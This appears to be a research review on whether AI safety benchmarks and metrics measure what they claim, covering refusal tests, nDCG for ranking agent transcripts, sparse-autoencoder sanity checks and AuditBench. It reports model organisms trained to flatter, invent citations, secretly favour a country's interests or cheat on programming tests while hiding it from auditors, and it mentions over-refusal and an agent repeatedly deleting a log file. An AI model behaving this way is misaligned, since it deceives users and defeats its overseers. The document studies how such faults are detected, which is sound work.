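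Later studies support the concern but make it more specific. Desai and colleagues found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability tests than to tests of other safety concepts, but the average difference was only 0.04. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that the link between safety and capability scores can depend on the metric. In the R-Judge benchmark, models decide whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. Scores on a general-knowledge test correlated at 0.71 with balanced accuracy on R-Judge, but at 0.16 with the share of safe records correctly identified.

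R-Judge's main metric is F1, and 52.7% of its records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has perfect recall and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69, regardless of which models the researchers chose to test. Five of the 21 models in the study scored lower than that.

### Separating size from ability

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains why the usual statistics fail to separate a model's ability from its size. Factor analysis came from research on people and doesn't account for the size of the test-taker. Larger language models do better on almost everything, so the main factor in their scores tends to be a proxy for size. Scaling laws, which predict performance from size, do account for it, but they treat benchmark scores as free of measurement error.

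Kearns combines factor analysis with scaling laws in a "structured capabilities" model, where an AI model's size influences several hidden capabilities, and these influence benchmark scores, with some error. On results from a public leaderboard, the combined model fitted better than ordinary factor analysis after accounting for complexity, and it predicted scores on unseen tasks better than the scaling-law approach. These were capability tests, so the same structure may not fit refusal. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) makes a related adjustment, removing the trend with release date before looking for factors, but notes that this trend includes real progress.

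*Zipbench* (2026) reports that on four well-known benchmarks, a single ordering of items from easy to hard fitted all 20 models. One trait would produce that pattern, but so could several traits that all grow with model size.

### When audits of the same benchmark disagree

Several of these studies use HarmBench, and their results seem to conflict. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, another refusal test. That looks like good evidence that the two measure a shared trait, but Stewart and colleagues found that HarmBench doesn't measure a single trait. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 296 HarmBench items, almost exactly the number left when the copyright prompts are removed, so their result probably applies to the items that come closest to measuring the same thing. Desai and colleagues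 found uneven agreement among refusal tests, but they compared a wider range of tests, including multiple-choice questions and jailbreaks.

The studies also describe over-refusal differently. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones that look harmful as opposite ends of one factor, "refusal strictness". Desai and colleagues also found a negative correlation between the two (−0.42), but concluded from item-level results that they must be modelled as separate traits. Their single-trait model cannot represent tests whose scores move in opposite directions. They reversed the scores of some other tests for this reason, but don't describe doing so here. One trait with two ends may therefore fit both sets of results. In either case, a HarmBench score should be reported with an over-refusal score.

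The studies agree on BBQ once questions that the passage answers are separated from those it doesn't. Ren and colleagues found a strong link with capability only for the first kind. Desai and colleagues later averaged accuracy over both kinds and found that the average was more closely related to reasoning tests than to other bias tests. They note that BBQ accuracy was the only bias result reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

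Factor names call for particular caution. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call their third factor "contextual harm". Its two benchmarks are AdvBench, which they list as a test of refusing harmful requests, and Health-ORSC. These are also the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by string matching, so the factor may partly reflect that method's errors.

### Models as a sample of test-takers

Human tests often have thousands of test-takers, enough to estimate each item's properties well. These estimates are less stable when only a small sample of models is tested. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, the 25 most discriminating HarmBench items in one half kept only 38% of their discrimination in the other. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 76%. Correlations between whole benchmarks are also unstable in small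 samples. Wang and colleagues at first saw a trade-off between two agent-safety scores, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. A quarter of random seven-model subsets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

The models are not independent either, because many share ancestors and training data. Leaving out a single company's models shifted Wang and colleagues' correlation across 18 models to as low as −0.22 or as high as 0.39, depending on the company. Resampling whole families of models, as Desai and colleagues did, gives more realistic margins of error, though different families can still share data.

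Item properties also change. If a developer trains a model on prompts like those in HarmBench, the HarmBench items become easier for that model, while its behaviour elsewhere may stay the same. New model releases also saturate items that were once useful, as happened in three of the HELM Safety datasets. Broad patterns seem to last longer than the properties of individual items. Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for models released before and after October 2024, and eight of their nine main results held in both groups.

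The last assumption is that a trait causes the answers, which correlations between models can't establish. An experiment can come closer. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) compared safety-trained models with versions whose safety training had been undone, and large models with small ones. A judge's ratings of "concerning" behaviour changed strongly with safety training. Its ratings of the scenario's realism changed with model size but not with safety training. Because the researchers changed the property themselves, they didn't need a large random sample of models to see which scores changed with it.

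The parts of some safety scores may not need a common cause. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies by adding up five signs, such as pulse and breathing. The total can be useful even if the signs don't correlate. A safety benchmark can also work as a checklist, in which case weak correlations between its parts aren't a defect. But the total then doesn't measure a general tendency to behave safely, and a good result on one part can hide a dangerous result on another.

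## Which checks would expose a borrowed metric that no longer works?

Seven checks would expose most borrowed metrics that no longer work. A researcher first writes down the claim the score has to support and lists the metric's assumptions. The researcher then scores methods that can't have the property the metric is supposed to measure, damages good inputs on purpose, and tries cases with known answers. The last two checks are comparing the score with a separately measured outcome and testing the metric under the conditions of use. The early checks take hours and the later ones can take months, so it makes sense to run them in this order. Each check misses faults that another can catch, and even a metric that passes all seven may not be valid.

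### A search-engine score for a safety reviewer

Suppose a company wants to rank transcripts of its AI agents' work so that a safety reviewer, who has time to read five a day, sees the most worrying ones. To choose between two ranking programs, the company could borrow normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a standard score for search engines and recommender systems. Each relevant result earns credit, and the credit shrinks further down the list:

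DCG = Σ relᵣ / log₂(r + 1)

nDCG = DCG / ideal DCG

Here relᵣ is 1 if the result at rank *r* is relevant and 0 if it isn't, and the ideal DCG is the DCG of the best possible ranking. *A Survey of Recommender System Techniques and the Ecommerce Domain* (2022) explains that dividing by the ideal DCG keeps nDCG between 0 and 1.

Relevant results in the top five earn 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39, which add up to 2.95. Suppose seven of the day's transcripts are relevant: five near-copies of incident A, in which an agent kept deleting the same log file, and one transcript each of incidents B and C. One program fills all five slots with copies of A. The other puts A, B and C at ranks 1, 2 and 4, with harmless transcripts in between and at the end:

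Five copies of A: 2.95 / 2.95 = 1.00

Three separate incidents: (1 + 0.63 + 0.43) / 2.95 = 0.70

A company that trusted nDCG would pick the first program, and its reviewer would learn about one incident instead of three.

### State the claim

The company needs to know which program helps a reviewer find more separate problems. Writing this down makes the trouble with nDCG easier to see, because its formula has no term for separate problems.

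Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a framework from political science for turning a vague idea into a number, with four levels. The background concept is the broad idea with all its competing meanings, such as "worrying behaviour". The systematised concept is an explicit definition in terms of things people can observe, such as "separate incidents in which an agent did something its user had not authorised". Measurement instruments are the labelling guidelines, classifiers and formulas that put the definition into practice. The measurements are the resulting numbers, here 1.00 and 0.70. The company's definition is fine, but its instrument doesn't match it.

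According to Wallach and colleagues, machine-learning researchers often go straight from a background concept to an instrument without writing a definition in between, which leaves it unclear what the instrument should measure. A written definition also lets people without technical training object to it. In their main example, researchers want to measure text that demeans social groups, and define it by patterns such as comparing a group to animals. A disabled person who knows nothing about classifiers could point out that the list leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational".

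Salaudeen and colleagues allow researchers to start from the other end, with a score that already exists, and ask which claims it can support. They work through GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry:

| Claim based on a high GPQA score | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model answers such multiple-choice questions accurately | The questions cover the subjects, and the result holds in other settings |
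| The model answers scientific questions in general accurately | The above, plus evidence that GPQA scores predict this |
| The model reasons well in general | All of the above, plus evidence that GPQA measures reasoning and not memorised knowledge |

This approach suits borrowed metrics because it can show which part of a result is still valid. An nDCG of 1.00 supports the claim that the first program puts relevant transcripts at the top. But a researcher can always narrow a claim until the score supports it, and the narrower claim may be useless.

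### List the assumptions

A metric's assumptions are easiest to find by asking why its formula made sense in its original field:

| Assumption behind nDCG | In web search | For the safety reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| A relevant result is worth the same whatever came before it | Copies do little harm if one good page is enough | A second copy of an incident adds almost nothing |
| Lower ranks are worth less | People often stop reading early | The reviewer reads all five |
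| Results outside the top five don't matter | Searchers rarely need every relevant page | Each missed incident could be serious |

None of the three holds for the reviewer. Moving incident C from rank 4 to rank 3 raises the second program's nDCG from 0.70 to 0.72, although the reviewer reads the same transcripts either way. If there were 50 separate incidents, a program that put any five of them at the top would score 1.00 even though the reviewer would not read the other 45.

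Wallach and colleagues argue that researchers must re-examine an instrument's validity whenever they use it in a new context, even if it worked well in the old one. Listing the metric's assumptions is the easiest way to begin. This catches mismatches that people can work out from the formula, but it misses assumptions that nobody thinks of and doesn't show how much a broken assumption changes the results.

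### Score something that can't have the property

A null baseline shows how much of a score requires no skill. The centre prior does this for gaze scores. For nDCG, the obvious null is a random order. If at least five transcripts are relevant, its average nDCG equals the share of transcripts that are relevant. An nDCG of 0.50 is therefore far better than chance if 1% of transcripts are relevant, but no better than chance if half of them are. Ranking transcripts by length would be a harder baseline to beat, since more can go wrong in a long transcript.

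Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built null baselines for the standard scores of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE has an encoder, which decides when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction in the network's activations. The researchers set one or the other to random values and froze it during training. In a softer version, they let the decoder's directions move, but only slightly. If the scores measured how well an SAE had learned the network's real features, these crippled SAEs should have done much worse:

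| Score | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of activation variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These baselines may deserve some of their high scores, because they can still learn. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can learn when each random direction is useful. In the softer version, a direction can also turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to pick up real information about the network. Even so, a researcher who reports an interpretability score of 0.90 as proof that an SAE found the network's features has to explain why a largely random SAE gets 0.87.

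Null baselines expose scores that are high for uninteresting reasons. A score that beats one is responding to something, but possibly not to what it is meant to measure. For example, both of the company's ranking programs would easily beat a random order.

### Damage a good input

If a metric measures quality, making an output worse in a known way should lower the score. The two label tests for neuron descriptions work like this. To test nDCG, a researcher could start with the best possible top five, A, B, C, A, A, and replace B and C with more copies of A. The reviewer's list then omits two of the three incidents, but nDCG stays at 1.00.

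Retrieval researchers already have a repair. *FAIR* (2021) traces it to a 2008 paper by Clarke and colleagues. Their diversity-aware version, α-nDCG, multiplies a result's credit by (1 − α) for each earlier result on the same subject. With α = 0.5, the value in *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026), a second copy of an incident earns half credit and a third earns a quarter:

| Top five | Incidents found | nDCG | α-nDCG |
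|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A, A | 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| A, B, harmless, C, harmless | 3 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| A, B, C, A, A | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The repaired score puts the two programs in the right order and falls when copies replace separate incidents. But it still scores the third list higher than the second, though both show the reviewer the same three incidents. Somebody also has to label which transcripts belong to the same incident and choose α. *Evaluating Fairness in Argument Retrieval* (2021) notes that α = 0 gives plain nDCG and that higher values give more weight to variety and less to relevance. *An Axiomatic Analysis of Diversity Evaluation Metrics* (2018) compared such scores with a list of formal requirements and found that α-nDCG meets the requirement to penalise redundancy but fails several others, so a repaired metric needs checking too.

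Researchers can also damage the model instead of the output. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced language models' trained weights with random numbers, erasing everything the models had learned. In many settings, SAEs trained on the randomized models had interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs trained on the original models.

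*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, ran the same check on one small model. SAEs from the trained model did clearly better than SAEs from the random model on most scores that use labelled concepts, but worse on one. A classifier that read the models' activations directly was right 94% of the time with the trained model and 84% with the random one.

The 84% is possible because, even after the damage, a random network still passes on information about the words it reads. One of its features can therefore respond to a single word, and a description of that feature can be correct. The experiments show that a high interpretability score is poor evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned, but they don't show that the scores are wrong about when features fire. Damage tests catch insensitive metrics only for the kinds of damage researchers try, and researchers have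 to know what each kind destroys.

### Use cases with known answers

In a known-answer test, researchers create data with a known right answer and check whether methods that find it score higher on the metric. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations by adding together a few features at a time from a list of 3,200. They then trained four SAE designs on these activations, setting each to the correct number of features and the correct average number active. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. Comparing them by explained variance would therefore have missed that three had recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth had recovered 43%.

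Real language models don't come with a list of features, so researchers deliberately train models to have a known fault they can look for. These are called model organisms, after laboratory animals such as fruit flies. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 of them from Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations and secretly favouring Russia's interests. Half of the models learned a behaviour from documents describing it and half from chats demonstrating it. The researchers then used one of two kinds of training to stop each model confessing.

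Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the investigator, questioning each model and submitting ten guesses about what was wrong with it. A run succeeded if a classifier judged that any guess matched the planted behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded. Some extra tools helped a lot, and the best, which generated varied openings for the model to continue, raised success to 58.0%. Others lowered it, such as steering the model's activations towards honesty, which reduced success to 22.3%, partly because steered models often reported faults they didn't have.

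The ten guesses need their own null baseline, because an investigator that never spoke to the model could guess flattery and self-promotion every time and sometimes be right.

Results also depend on how researchers plant a behaviour. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents. It was 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned it from chats and had stronger training against confessing. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A researcher who had tested only the easiest models would have recommended tools that barely help on the hardest ones.

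Known-answer tests catch metrics that reward the wrong answer when the right one is available. They can miss faults that appear only in natural cases, and a metric can pass because a planted answer is unusually easy to find.

### Compare the score with a separate outcome

Jung and colleagues' comparison of questionnaire scores with models' behaviour is an example of this check, and it overturned the obvious reading of the scores. *AuditBench* contains another. To develop their tools quickly, Sheshadri and colleagues judged whether each tool's output was informative about the planted behaviour. They then measured whether the tool helped the investigator identify that behaviour. Tools whose output was judged informative often didn't help. For one model that cheated on programming tests, an SAE gave a real clue by pointing to features about the format of competitive programming problems, but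 investigators responded with general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

For systems already in use, monitoring can provide the outcome. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, point to medicine, where trials before approval can't reveal every side effect. Reports to a US database helped reveal heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and new dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. Similarly, AI developers could compare benchmark results with what later goes wrong. If users often misunderstand generated code that passes every test, the tests should also check whether people can read it.

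The company with two ranking programs could run each for a month and count the separate incidents that reviewers confirm. It would also need people to read a random sample of the transcripts that neither program ranked highly. Otherwise the count, like the metric, would omit incidents that both programs missed. For the rarest and most serious harms, reviewers may find no incidents to count.

### Test at the threshold and base rate of use

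A metric can pass every earlier check in the laboratory and still mislead about the setting where people will use it. Salaudeen and colleagues note that even a perfect measurement can support a false claim if someone sets the wrong threshold. The reviewer reads five transcripts a day, so an nDCG calculated over the top 100 could favour a program whose first five results are worse. On a day with no incidents, the ideal DCG is zero and nDCG is undefined, so an evaluator may leave that day out even though the reviewer still reads five harmless transcripts. If incidents are rare, most days may be like that.

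Yu and colleagues show how to carry a benchmark score through to its consequences, with a rough estimate of what copyright violations might cost a medium-sized service:

| Factor | Estimate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate on HarmBench copyright requests | 0.6% |
| Share of queries that are relevant attacks | 1% |
| Share of violations that lead to a lawsuit | 0.2% |
| Queries per year | 3.6 million |
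| Average damages | $31,591 |

The product is about $14,000 a year. The 1% is the share of queries that resemble any kind of jailbreak, not only those about copyright, which probably inflates the estimate. Yu and colleagues offer it only as an order of magnitude. Still, a reader can dispute each factor separately, which isn't possible with a failure rate of 0.6% alone.

Base rates may shift as users change what they ask for and attackers look for requests that a detector misses, so operators have to repeat this check for as long as the system is in use.

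### How often researchers validate their measures

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks between 2018 and 2024. Of these papers, 53.4% presented evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. That figure relies on a loose definition of evidence, since it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Fewer papers compared the benchmark with others for a similar purpose (35.2%) or with a more realistic setting (31.2%). Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models.

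The reviewers' labels were only moderately reliable. When two people coded the same 46 papers, their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

Yu and colleagues found more specific gaps in the 210 safety benchmarks they examined, though they describe their counts as indicative rather than exact. Of these benchmarks, 81% test only for known risks using preset triggers, and 68% cover only a single exchange, although many real conversations and agent tasks are much longer. Nearly all (94%) mention uncertainty, mostly in disclaimers. Only 34% specify which risks they leave out, although that is about the least a list of assumptions should include.

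Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for benchmark designers. They suggest that designers publish the completed list with a reason for every skipped item. This would show readers which checks nobody had done, though it wouldn't make a benchmark valid.

### Objections

Several of the checks work even when the right answers are unknown, which matters because safety researchers may borrow a metric precisely because they lack those answers. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) studies planted faults because, with natural misbehaviour, the truth is often unknown and other causes are hard to rule out. A null baseline, however, requires only a method that can't have the property being measured. A damage test requires only confidence that one output is worse than another, which is much easier to establish than how good either one is.

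Critics have a strong case that planted behaviour may also differ from the natural kind. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes one difference in its title. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that such traces may make their models easier to audit than models whose faults developed more diffusely.

The bias can also make a tool look worse than it is, if the models it is tested on are damaged. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that training often damages model organisms in ways that the usual check for the planted behaviour doesn't reveal. Two of the models examined each showed their planted behaviour 71% of the time, but one of them repeated itself in ordinary conversation. Across 19 models, a tool called the logit lens, which translates a network's intermediate activations into words, recovered the behaviour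 better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76).

Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a model organism keeps its general abilities and that its written reasoning and activations still resemble those of the original model. They found that blending its weights with the original's helped preserve these qualities. These steps improve the test models, but nobody knows how closely any of them resemble a model that became deceptive by itself. The best available precaution is to plant each behaviour in several ways and distrust any result that holds for only one of them.

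A more practical worry is the money and computing time that evaluation takes, since developers release new models every few weeks. Weidinger and colleagues report that a single run of HELM, a broad set of benchmarks, on 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in fees for commercial models and 20,000 hours of computing time for open ones. *AuditBench* needed 16 runs for each combination of 56 models and 13 tool settings, or 11,648 investigations. Results also go out of date. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study in which 29 of 60 well-known benchmarks had largely stopped distinguishing between the best models.

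Few teams have the resources to run all seven checks on every model. But the fault in nDCG took a few lines of arithmetic to find, and a developer can rerun null baselines and damage tests automatically with each release. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest demanding more evidence where a wrong claim could do more harm, so a score used in medical triage needs stricter validation than one used for puzzle games. By that standard, a score used in deciding whether a powerful model is safe to release should also get the checks that take the most resources.

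Some researchers would rather drop borrowed metrics and design new ones for AI. New metrics can avoid assumptions about human test-takers or web searchers, but they need the same checks. Automated interpretability scores were designed for neural networks, yet partly random SAEs still scored 0.87 on them. Ulurmak and Kurban call for validating new measures of models' internal workings before anyone uses them as safety metrics. A borrowed metric at least comes with a record of its faults. By 2008, retrieval researchers had found that nDCG didn't account for copies and had fixed it, so a safety team that read their work could start from the fixed version.
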